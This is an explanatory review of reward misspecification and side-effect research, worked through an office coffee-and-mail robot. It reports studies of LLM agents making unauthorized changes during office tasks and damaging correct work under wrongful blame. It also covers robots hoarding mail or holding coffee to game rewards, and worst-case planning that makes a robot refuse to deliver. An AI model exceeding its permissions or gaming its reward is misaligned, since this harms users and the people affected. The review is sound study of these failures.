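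These results, from 2018 and 2019, show that the methods can work under favourable conditions. Turner and colleagues' penalized robots planned with perfect models, except for one version that learned without a model and failed the off-switch test. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 in each environment and kept the one with the best true performance, including safety. The designer of a real robot could choose β this way only if they could already measure the side effects. Krakovna and colleagues also say that their exact calculation is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states.

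### Agents directed by language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to software agents that use a language model to choose actions such as sending an email or changing a calendar. The method replaces the auxiliary values with scores from other evaluators and adjusts the penalty's strength as errors occur.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make unauthorized changes during ordinary office work. Each of its 201 tasks specifies which changes the user has permitted, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as a side effect. This avoids having to list every possible harm, but someone must write the permissions for each task. The test measures only whether an agent exceeded its permissions, so a harmless extra comment on a ticket counts as much as a damaging email.

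Eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of those runs affected people outside the organization. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was about twice as high when the item to be changed was linked to others, such as a meeting in a recurring series, as when it was not.

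Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "Alice's email" when two emails fit. The agent should ask which one the user means, so the benchmark sets no goal for these tasks and counts every run as successful. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the share was 4.1%, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what the user asked and also something the user did not authorize.

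Like the robot with the vase, agents can also undo their own good work, though for a different reason. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested them on 365 tasks in which a user wrongly blamed correct, finished work for a later problem. Agents sometimes damaged the work while trying to fix it, more often when they had just finished it than when saved evidence showed it was correct.

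## How a reward for coffee and mail goes wrong

A robot can stain a carpet even when its reward for the delivery is right. That reward can also be wrong, and then better planning makes the robot's behaviour worse. Reward misspecification is any difference between the reward as written and what the designer wants. Reward hacking is scoring well on the written reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate both with King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and loses his food and his daughter. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) object that the term "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed reward. The objection fits the office robot, since value iteration only finds the behaviour with the highest total reward.

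The survey by Boutilier and colleagues gives several rewards for coffee and mail, and several descriptions of how the office works, each to illustrate a different point about modelling. A designer who takes the reward from one example and the transition probabilities from another can end up with a robot that keeps the mail, drops it or avoids the user. The survey does not combine its examples in this way, and it does not include the calculations for these three failures.

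### Mail that stays with the robot

In the small model, the mail feature M becomes false when the robot delivers the mail, but in the full model it becomes false when the robot picks the mail up. Suppose the designer overlooks this and copies the small model's reward into the full model, so that the robot receives 1 for each stage in which M is false.

Suppose that every move succeeds, the office is two moves from the mailroom, and a letter arrives with probability 0.2 at each stage when the box is empty. A robot that never leaves the mailroom can empty the box as soon as a letter comes. The box is empty at 80% of stages, so the robot earns 0.8 per stage. A robot that delivers each letter needs six actions per round: it picks up the mail, moves twice, hands the mail over and moves twice to get back. Sometimes it also has to wait for the next letter. On average, a round takes 7.31 stages and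 the box is empty for 4 of them, so the robot earns 4/7.31 ≈ 0.55 per stage.

Delivering the mail therefore lowers the score. Each round trip loses 1.85 points because new mail lies in the box while the robot is away. Even after bringing the user coffee, the robot may leave with the letters still in its basket, because handing them over would take a stage it could spend returning to the mailroom.

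The delivery robot in *Social Impact* puts all the mail in the garbage so that none is undelivered. The office robot can get the same effect on its score by keeping the mail in its own basket. The variable RHM records only whether the robot has mail, so the basket never fills up, and hoarding is easier in the model than it would be in a real office.

This failure disappears under the survey's reward, which is 10 for each stage in which neither the mailbox nor the robot holds mail. The hoarding robot then earns nothing once it has its first letter, while the delivering robot earns 2.8 per stage.

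### Lost mail that counts as delivered

The reward of 10 per stage has its own flaw, since the robot also earns it after losing the mail. In a later example in the survey, a robot carrying coffee out of the hallway spills it with probability 0.3. Whenever the robot spills the coffee or hands it to the user, it also has a 0.5 probability of losing any mail it is carrying.

Suppose the robot is in the hallway with a letter, one move from the office. Without coffee, it moves to the office, hands over the letter and earns 10 points per stage from then on. With coffee, it has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 probability of losing the letter on the way, in which case the points start one stage earlier. Carrying coffee therefore raises the expected score by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, only because the robot might drop the letter. If it could pick up a cup without losing time, it would do so even when nobody had ordered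 coffee.

The same gap can change the order of the deliveries. The survey's penalty of 2 for undelivered mail applies only while the mail is in the box or in the robot's hands, so it also stops when the robot loses the mail. Suppose the robot is at the office with both the coffee and the mail, and an open coffee request carries a penalty of 3 per stage. Handing over the coffee satisfies the request with probability 0.95.

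| First action in the office | Expected penalty at the next stage | Letters that reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 0.05 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.15 | 50% |
| Deliver mail | 3.00 | 100% |

The robot delivers the coffee first. Over the whole visit, this order scores about 1.9 points more, a small part of which comes from the time saved when there is no letter left to hand over. But most users would rather wait one more stage for coffee than lose half their mail.

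A one-time penalty of 4 for each lost letter is enough to reverse the order. The designer has to attach it to the step in which the letter disappears, because the state afterwards is the same as after a delivery. Alternatively, the designer could add a count of undelivered letters to the state. A feature that is simply true until the user has received all the mail would not be enough, because once a letter is lost for good, it stays true whatever the robot does, and later letters no longer affect the score.

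### Requests that depend on where the robot is

Boutilier and colleagues mention a user who asks for coffee only when the robot ends a stage in the office, and then with probability 0.2. The example comes from their discussion of how to write down actions with related effects. If the robot receives a penalty of 3 for each stage with an open request, it does best to stay out of the office.

Suppose that all actions succeed and the coffee room is two moves from the office. An attentive robot fetches coffee in advance, waits with it in the office, hands it over when the user asks, and goes to fetch the next cup. A round takes 9.2 stages on average, and a request is open during 2 of them. In one round out of five, the user asks again just as the robot hands over the previous cup, and that request stays open for the whole trip. The attentive robot therefore loses 6 points per round, or 0.65 per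 stage, while a robot that stays away loses nothing.

If a request is already open in the morning, the robot does bring the coffee, since the penalty would otherwise continue all day. It then leaves at once unless the user has already asked again, which happens with probability 0.2. The user therefore gets 1.25 coffees on average before the robot stays away for good. *Social Impact* describes the same behaviour in a robot whose goal is to have no unfulfilled tasks, and which hides so that nobody can give it new ones.

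The designer might reward deliveries instead, or as well:

| Reward for coffee | Attentive robot, points per stage | Absent robot, points per stage | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 per stage with an open request | −0.65 | 0 | stays away |
| +10 per delivery | 1.09 | 0 | waits in the office |
| −3 per stage and +5 per delivery | −0.11 | 0 | stays away |
| −3 per stage and +10 per delivery | 0.43 | 0 | waits in the office |

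The robot stays away if each delivery earns less than 6 points, and otherwise spends its spare time in the user's office, because its presence leads to orders. The model doesn't show whether this is good service, because the reward per delivery is the same whether the user wanted coffee all along or asked only because a robot with a cup was standing there. *Social Impact* gives an example of the same weakness, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for each mess it removes can make messes in order to clean them. The office robot couldn't do this in the lab, but only because none of its actions makes the lab less tidy.

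The penalty fails because CR records only requests for coffee, and the user may want coffee just as much when the robot is away. Adding a feature for whether the user wants coffee would fix the reward but make planning harder, because the robot could no longer observe the full state from outside the office. It would have to visit now and then to check.

Modeling spills in the hallway and a user who asks in person makes the transition probabilities more realistic, but such changes can break an unchanged reward. A designer who revises the model therefore has to check the reward again, even if the user's wishes haven't changed.

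### Holding coffee as an end in itself

Designers can also go wrong by rewarding a useful step on the way to the goal. The user gains nothing when the robot merely holds a cup, but the robot can't deliver coffee without one, so a few points for holding it may seem like harmless encouragement. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a paper accepted for the 2026 AAAI conference, show how badly this can turn out. Their example has three states, which they call the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. For a coffee robot, these can stand for waiting, holding coffee and delivering it:

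| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | holding coffee with probability ε, otherwise waiting | waiting |
| Holding coffee | −1 | delivering | holding coffee |
| Delivering | M | waiting | waiting |

In each cycle, a robot that always moves spends an average of 1/ε stages waiting, one stage holding coffee and one stage delivering. It therefore spends 1/(1 + 2ε) of its time waiting and ε/(1 + 2ε) on each of the other two activities, which matches the shares in the paper.

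Let a delivery earn 100 points and let ε be 1/50. A round then takes 52 stages and earns 99 points, or 1.90 per stage, the best possible average. Now suppose the designer replaces the −1 for holding coffee with a proxy reward of 5:

Always deliver: (5 + 100) / 52 ≈ 2.02 per stage

Hold the coffee forever: 5 per stage

The robot picks up one cup and never lets go of it, because it earns 5 at every stage it holds the cup. A delivery earns 100, but it sends the robot back to wait for about 50 stages. Under the true reward, holding the cup forever earns −1 per stage, the worst possible average.

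The robot keeps the cup if the proxy reward for holding it exceeds 100ε/(1 + ε). This threshold depends heavily on how long the robot has to wait between cups:

| Chance of leaving the waiting state | Average wait in stages | Reward for holding above which the robot never delivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 33.3 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 1/50 | 50 | 1.96 |
| 1/500 | 500 | 0.20 |

A reward of 5 is harmless on a busy morning and ruins the service on a quiet one.

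#### The theorem

Marklund and colleagues describe the designer's mistake as a mixture of reward and value. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

Here r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. In the example, holding coffee has a true reward of −1, but its value is 95 points higher than the value of waiting, because a delivery comes next. So even a small share of V* makes holding coffee look attractive.

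According to the theorem, however small the minimum degree of conflation β is, every policy that maximizes the average proxy reward earns a true average of −1, the worst possible, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β². At M = 100 this covers only degrees above 0.3, but solving the example directly gives a threshold of about 0.03. The proxy reward of 5 corresponds to a degree of about 0.06, which is above that threshold.

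Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem only for their three states, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings. They suggest the danger is greatest when the robot can rarely revisit states with high reward but can often revisit states with high value and low reward.

The result also depends on the discount factor, which sets how much weight the robot gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, holding the coffee forever is worth 5/0.05 = 100, while delivering this cup and then keeping the next one is worth 125, so the robot delivers. At 0.99, the same two plans are worth 500 and 430, so the robot keeps its cup. The switch happens at about 0.97, and a designer who tested the reward only with lower discount factors would not see the problem.

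#### Agents that stopped halfway

Similar behaviour has occurred in experiments. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues in which agents learned to play Atari games from learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. As in the three-state example, the agent could collect reward at every step by staying where it was, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game and cut off all further reward.

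The explanation fits other cases less closely. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a separate error, a reward for almost catching the suspect. In a well-known boat race, the designers rewarded hitting targets along the course, and the boat circled, hitting the same targets without finishing a lap. In work by Randløv and Alstrøm from 1998, a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal and lost none for moving away, so it circled the goal indefinitely.

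### Rewarding progress without changing the best plan

The bicycle suggests a repair: whatever the robot earns for getting closer, it must lose for moving away. Marklund and colleagues credit Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell with the classic version of this idea, from 1999. Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each step from s to the next state s′:

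F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added rewards cancel over a run. For the first T steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero, and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This number depends only on where the robot starts, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For average reward, γ is 1 and the sum is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). This sum is bounded, so its average over the stages approaches zero as their number grows.

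In the three-state example, suppose holding coffee has a potential of 5 and the other two states have a potential of 0. With γ = 1, the robot gains 5 points when it picks up the cup, gains nothing while holding it, and loses 5 when it moves on to the delivery. A full round still earns 99 points, and holding the cup forever still earns −1 per stage. The bonus is still 5 points, but the robot can no longer collect it repeatedly.

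The potential can even be V* itself. Adding V* to the reward at every stage produced the worst possible behaviour, but adding the difference in V* between successive states leaves the best policy unchanged. It also makes that policy easy to find, since the robot only has to compare immediate rewards. In practice nobody knows V* in advance. Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and others trained agents on an approximation of this ideal shaped reward, learned from people's preferences, and that the agents did poorly in a set of tasks that end after a limited time.

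#### Where the guarantee stops

The cancellation leaves a final term when the run ends after a fixed number of stages. In the small model, a robot holding coffee with one stage left can attempt a delivery that earns 3 with probability 0.3. If holding coffee has a potential of 5 and γ is 1, the attempt is worth 0.3 × (3 − 5) = −0.6 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot keeps the coffee. Without shaping, the attempt is worth 0.9. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential of every state to 0 at the end of the run. The robot then loses 5 points whatever it does, so it tries to deliver.

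The formula must also use the same discount factor as the planner. If the planner uses γ = 0.9 and the designer leaves γ out of the formula, the robot receives the correct shaping reward plus an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at every step. Holding coffee would then earn an unintended 0.5 per step. That is too little to stop a delivery worth 100, but the robot could prefer holding the coffee to attempting a delivery worth 3 if the attempts seldom succeeded.

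Shaping also preserves the mistakes in the original reward. A robot that hoards the mail because M is false will still hoard it, whatever potential the designer chooses. Shaping helps robots that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise try many actions before they receive any reward. It doesn't help a planner that runs value iteration to the end, since that calculation already carries the reward for a delivery back to the steps that lead to it.

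### How people write rewards

To see whether experienced designers make such mistakes outside small examples, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers in which a system learned to drive by trial and error. They included all such papers they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from respected automated driving venues. They examined ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors, and nine of those gave enough information to calculate the return of a whole trip.

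| What Knox and colleagues looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a driving habit instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Shaping kept separate from the true reward | none of the 8 papers with shaping that they examined in detail |
| Crashing halfway ranked above staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Safer driving required than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17 | none of 9 rewards |
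| Reward tuned by trial and error | all 8 papers whose authors described their process |

The rewarded habits included staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. Each is a means to good driving but can also conflict with it. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one paper, on a racing game, the designers noticed that their car did not take the best line because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

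The figures on crashes come from comparing whole trips. Anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a trip that ends in a collision halfway, but seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher, because the car earns points for progress before it hits anything. Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher than driving. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. Driving and parking tie when the chance of success p satisfies 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving would still score higher than parking at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk teenagers.

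The teenagers' crash rate is a rough estimate, and one of the nine rewards was for the racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. Knox and colleagues also calculated the totals without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount factor in training. These points affect the exact numbers more than the conclusion, because the crash rates implied by the rewards are so far from acceptable.

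Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty for crashing can teach a car that is still learning to drive never to move, since it would crash on almost every trip. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

The same comparison of whole runs would reveal the flaw in the office robot's rewards. The designer could calculate the scores for a day when the letters stay in the basket and a day when the user receives them. Under the reward for an empty mailbox, the first day scores higher. The designer can do this in a few minutes without training the robot, but only after anticipating that the letters might stay in the basket.

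#### Tuning a reward until the robot behaves

In trial-and-error design, the designer writes a reward, trains a robot on it, watches the result, adjusts the reward and repeats. Knox and colleagues consider this reasonable when the behaviour shows the designer something new about what the task requires, or when the designer is adjusting only a separate shaping reward. Otherwise the final reward may suit only the conditions it was tested in. They suspect, for instance, that designers usually train the final system for longer than the trial versions, so nobody has seen what the reward leads to after that much training.

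In computational experiments, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*) found that a reward can be overfitted to the learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor and the learning rate. It then works well with those settings and worse with others. For the coffee robot, five points for holding coffee lead to good service at a discount factor of 0.95, but a designer who tuned the reward there would have no warning of what the robot does at 0.99.

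Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing rewards under controlled conditions meant to resemble an expert's usual work, and again found overfitting. They also found that the experts behind the faulty rewards typically judged how good each action was in each state and assigned rewards to match. But a learning algorithm maximizes the total reward, so rewards that rank every step correctly can still make the wrong plan best. In the three-state example, the robot never delivers the coffee, even though the rewards of 100 for delivering, 5 for holding coffee and 0 for waiting follow the order most people would choose.

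Some researchers now use language models to automate reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites methods such as REvolve, which evolves rewards using language models and human feedback, and RF-Agent, which uses a language-model agent to search for them. Automation lets researchers try many more rewards, but each trial is still scored by some measure of performance. If that measure were the number of stages with an empty mailbox, a faster search would still lead to a robot that hoards mail, only sooner.

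## Finding and correcting a wrong reward

A designer who compares whole runs can discover that a reward leads the robot to hoard mail, but only if the designer has already thought of hoarding. Some methods instead make the robot uncertain about its reward. The robot treats the reward values the designer wrote, or a person's answers and choices, as evidence of what the designer wants.

### The written reward as evidence

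A designer always writes a reward with some environment in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this to infer what the designer meant. If the reward leads to good behaviour in that environment, it is good evidence of what the designer wants for the things the environment contained, but poor evidence for everything else.

Let φ(ξ) count the features of a run ξ, such as the stages with an open coffee request, and let the weights w turn these counts into a return, w · φ(ξ). The designer's true weights are w\*, the written weights are w̃, and the training environment, the one the designer had in mind, is M̃. The likelihood of the written reward is

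P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The expectation covers the runs of a robot that plans with w̃ in M̃. The designer is therefore more likely to write weights that produce behaviour the true weights score highly. The number β measures the designer's skill: at 0 the designer writes at random, and at high values almost always picks the best reward available. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the robot's belief about the true weights after reading the written ones:

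P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · w\* · φ̃) / Z(w\*)

Here P(w\*) is the prior belief about w\*, φ̃ is the average feature count that w̃ produces in M̃, and Z(w\*) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing Z exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first uses a limited sample of rewards. The second infers the reward as if the robot had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour that w̃ produces.

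### A carpet the designer never saw

Suppose a designer wrote the office robot's reward for a building with tiled floors, giving coffee a weight of 3 and mail a weight of 1. The robot assigns equal probability to 3 and 1 as the right coffee weight. When its hands are empty and its horizon is long, a weight of 3 makes it put coffee first, and a weight of 1 makes it put mail first. Putting coffee first scores 1.67 points more than putting mail first if 3 is right, and 2.33 points less if 1 is right. At β = 1, the designer would write 3 with probability 0.84 if 3 is right and 0.09 if 1 is right, so a robot that reads a 3 should be about 90% sure that 3 is right.

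No run in the tiled building crosses a carpet, so the written reward is equally likely whatever the carpet penalty is, and the robot learns nothing about the penalty from it. Suppose the robot's belief gives probability 0.6 to no penalty for carrying coffee across a carpet, 0.3 to a penalty of 5, and 0.1 to a penalty of 20. The designer then moves the robot to an office where the direct route crosses a carpet and takes two stages, while a tiled detour takes five. The robot loses 3 points for each stage in which a request is open.

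| Route | Loss if no penalty | Loss if penalty is 5 | Loss if penalty is 20 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 6 | 11 | 26 | 9.5 | 26 |
| Detour | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward crosses the carpet. Averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so its doubt amounts to a fixed penalty of 3.5. To give the doubt more weight, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a set of rewards from the posterior and choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the set. Here that plan is the detour, provided the set includes the penalty of 20. With 20 samples, there is a 12% chance that it doesn't, and the robot then crosses the carpet.

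The method gives the wrong answer if the carpet was in the training building and the designer overlooked it. Suppose that building had the same two routes, and the designer could have written a penalty of either 0 or 20. A designer who wanted a penalty of 20 would have lost 11 points by leaving it out. At β = 1, the probability the robot assigns to a penalty of 20 falls from one in ten to about two in a million, because the method treats the omission as deliberate.

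### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld where a robot had to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, which the simulated designer had not anticipated. They compared how often the robot entered lava when it used inverse reward design and when it took the written reward literally.

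In the two simpler versions, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain. One version added lava, whose weight had made no difference in training. The other gave the robot two sensors whose readings always matched in training but differed on lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. The robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in the first version and, in the second, went to the target that both sensors registered as the target.

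The two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, with a different distribution for each terrain. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, fitted to 1,000 examples of those three terrains. When the fit used the raw numbers, inverse reward design did about as well as in the simpler versions. When a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three known terrains, every method did worse, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot could account for uncertainty in its reward.

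These results support the inference under its own assumptions. The designer was a program, the maps were small, and the true reward was a weighted sum of features. Real designers may make systematic mistakes, which the experiment did not test for.

### When caution stops the robot

A robot that plans for the worst-case reward avoids anything unfamiliar, including things the designer would like, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In an office, this caution more often causes a service to stop.

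Suppose every route to the user crosses the carpet. If the robot stays put, the user gets coffee five stages later than if the robot delivered it, so delivering is worth 15 points before any carpet penalty. On average, delivering is worth 15 − 3.5 = 11.5. The worst-case penalty, which the robot thinks has a one in ten chance of being real, reduces that value to −5, so the cautious robot stays put. If it also considered a penalty of 1,000 possible, it would refuse to deliver even when the user had no other way of getting coffee all morning.

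The robot's caution also depends on which plan is set to score 0. If staying still scores 0 under every possible reward, the robot moves only when moving scores above 0 under all the sampled rewards. Setting a different plan to 0 would favour that plan in the same way. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average behaviour from training to 0, which makes the robot prefer routes like the ones it already knows.

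They also tried choosing the worst reward separately at each step. For example, one sampled reward might have a penalty of 20 for carpet and another a penalty of 20 for rubber matting. A route over both loses 20 under either reward, but 40 if the worst reward is chosen separately for each floor. This stricter rule worked better in their tests, probably because a small sample rarely contained a single reward that penalized every dangerous terrain. It would also stop an office robot sooner. They expect progress to come from asking the designer follow-up questions.

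### Which question to ask

Few users would tolerate questions about everything a robot might disturb, so *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) has the robot ask one question about at most k features. The robot divides the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know about. It leaves the unknown ones alone until the user answers. A linear programme finds the best such policy by setting the frequency x(s, a) to zero in every state s where a forbidden or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

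The robot need not ask the user about unknown features that are irrelevant to its plan, and many are. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch and could cross a carpet, move one of two boxes or open a door to get there. The room also has a third box and another door, but the best route would never disturb these, whatever the user said about the other features. The algorithm finds the relevant features by first planning as if the robot may change any unknown feature. It then notes what the plan would change, forbids those changes and plans again.

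It then chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. For a question q, this is

MR(q) = max over q′ and Φ of { u(q′, Φ) − u(q, Φ) }

where q′ is another question of the same size, Φ is the set of features the user would in fact allow the robot to change, and u is the value of the best safe policy after the answer. Suppose the office robot has a safe route of 12 stages. It could take 7 stages if it may cross the carpet, 6 if it may both cross the carpet and open a door, and 8 if it may move a box. It can ask about two of the three.

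| The robot asks about | Case with the largest regret | Stages after this question | Stages after the best alternative | Regret in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carpet and door | only the box may change | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| carpet and box | carpet and door may change | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| door and box | carpet and door may change | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the box, although the fastest route needs the carpet and the door. Considering only the worst outcome would not help it choose what to ask, since the user might forbid everything and leave the robot with 12 stages whatever it asked. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared regret and worst value as criteria for choosing policies while a planner was still learning the reward. Policies chosen by regret did much better but took longer to compute.

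Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated offices with ten randomly placed carpets each. It always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than checking every combination. A greedy method, which builds the question a few features at a time, was nearly as good for very small questions. The algorithm's advantage over the greedy method was greatest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Maximum regret does not depend on how likely each answer is, so Zhang and colleagues also measured expected regret. Their algorithm still did better than the greedy method, except when the user was almost certain to allow or forbid everything.

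The 2018 method needs a safe route to begin with. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) deals with a robot that has none. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds an acceptable route or proves that none exists. It must reach the goal, so standing still doesn't count as a solution. Suppose both routes to the coffee room go through the same door and then cross different rugs. The probability that the robot is allowed to open the door is 0.5, and the probability that it is allowed to cross each rug is 0.6. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 for asking about the rugs first. Although a rug is more likely to be allowed, both routes are ruled out at once if the door is off limits.

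### When the user is wrong about the robot

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer roughly knows what the robot will do in the training environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) considers a user who is mistaken about the robot's abilities or surroundings. Suppose the user believes that the door to a carpeted lounge is locked, and so sets no penalty for entering the lounge. If the door is open and the lounge is a shortcut, the robot goes through it.

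Mechergui and Sreedharan represent the user's expectations as limits on how often the robot visits certain states, such as never visiting the lounge or visiting the office at least once. A reward is misspecified if it meets these expectations in the user's mental model of the robot but at least one optimal policy in the real world violates them.

They argue that sometimes no reward is right in both models. In their example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the user believes the reverse. Any reward that the user would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch. This happens because each reward is assigned to a state and an action, and the robot cannot act after pressing a switch, so only the press itself can be rewarded. If rewards were assigned to states alone, like the office robot's R(s), the user could reward the safe state, and the mistake about the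 switches would do no harm.

Their method works backwards from the reward in three steps, all of them linear programmes over state-action frequencies.

1. Using the user's model, it looks for best policies that visit a given state. If none does, the user may want the robot to avoid that state.
2. Still in the user's model, it looks for a best policy that never visits the state. If none exists, the user may want the robot to go there.
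3. Using the real model, it looks for a policy that avoids all the states from the first step and visits all those from the second.

The third programme allows violations at a cost. It minimizes the sum of the variables dᵢ ≥ 0, subject to the usual balance conditions and

x(sᵢ) = dᵢ for each state to avoid

x(sⱼ) + dⱼ ≥ ε for each state to visit

where ε is a small positive number. (The paper prints 0 for ε, but then every policy would meet the second condition.) If all the dᵢ are zero, the robot has a policy that meets every possible expectation. Otherwise, the positive ones show which states to ask about: "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to go there?" The computer updates the lists after each answer and solves the programme again.

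In the lounge example, the robot keeps to the hallway without asking. If a cupboard blocks the hallway, it asks whether it must avoid the lounge. It never asks whether the user would welcome the shortcut, because the third programme contains no reward and so does not distinguish a slow acceptable policy from a fast one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan compared three methods on five kinds of gridworld, with four sizes of each and five random layouts per size. The user's model contained small errors, such as leaving out a moving walkway or putting an obstacle in the wrong place.

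| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Expectation Alignment | no violated expectations; 1.4 to 14.25 questions and 3 to 225 seconds on average, depending on the grid |
| Simplified inverse reward design | 0.9 to 6 violated expectations on average, in under a second |
| Minimax-regret questions about two features | no problem solved within 30 minutes |

The comparison gives their method an advantage. Its policies meet the expectations by construction if the user model is correct and the answers are truthful. The version of inverse reward design used in the comparison had no posterior and could not ask questions, and the minimax-regret method had to treat every feature as unknown, so it had exponentially many policies to check. The low number of questions is better evidence for the method. In an 11 × 11 grid, it asked at most about 14 on average, far fewer than one for each square.

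### Learning from choices between short runs

A user may be unable to write a reward at all but can still recognize good behaviour. In preference-based learning, a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a computer fits a reward to many such choices. The usual formula is

P(clip 1 chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(G₂ − G₁))

where G₁ and G₂ are the sums of rewards within each clip, called partial returns. A one-point advantage gives a 73% chance of being chosen. The computer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

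The formula assumes that people ignore what happens after the clip ends. Suppose a robot in the coffee room needs four actions to fetch and deliver the coffee, and loses 3 points per action until it has done so. In one two-action clip, it gets the coffee and takes a step towards the office. In another, it wanders off and comes back. Both clips lose 6 points, so the formula predicts an even split, although nearly anyone would choose the first.

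Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, replace partial return with regret, the value lost through poor decisions. This is a different quantity from the regret used to choose questions. When actions have certain results, it is

regret = V\*(first state) − [sum of rewards + V\*(last state)]

The first clip has a regret of −12 − (−6 − 6) = 0, and the second has a regret of −12 − (−6 − 12) = 6. With regret, the formula predicts that people choose the first clip more than 99% of the time.

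To see which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online the rewards for a delivery van, then showed them clips of it driving. The van gained 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with smaller amounts for roads, coins and roadblocks. The researchers kept 1,812 choices from 50 people who understood the task. The prediction error was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. This means the partial return model gave the actual choice a typical probability of 54% and the regret model 57%, so regret fits better but neither model predicts a single choice well. When rewards were learned from few choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, but with many choices both models did well.

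#### What the learner mistakes for reward

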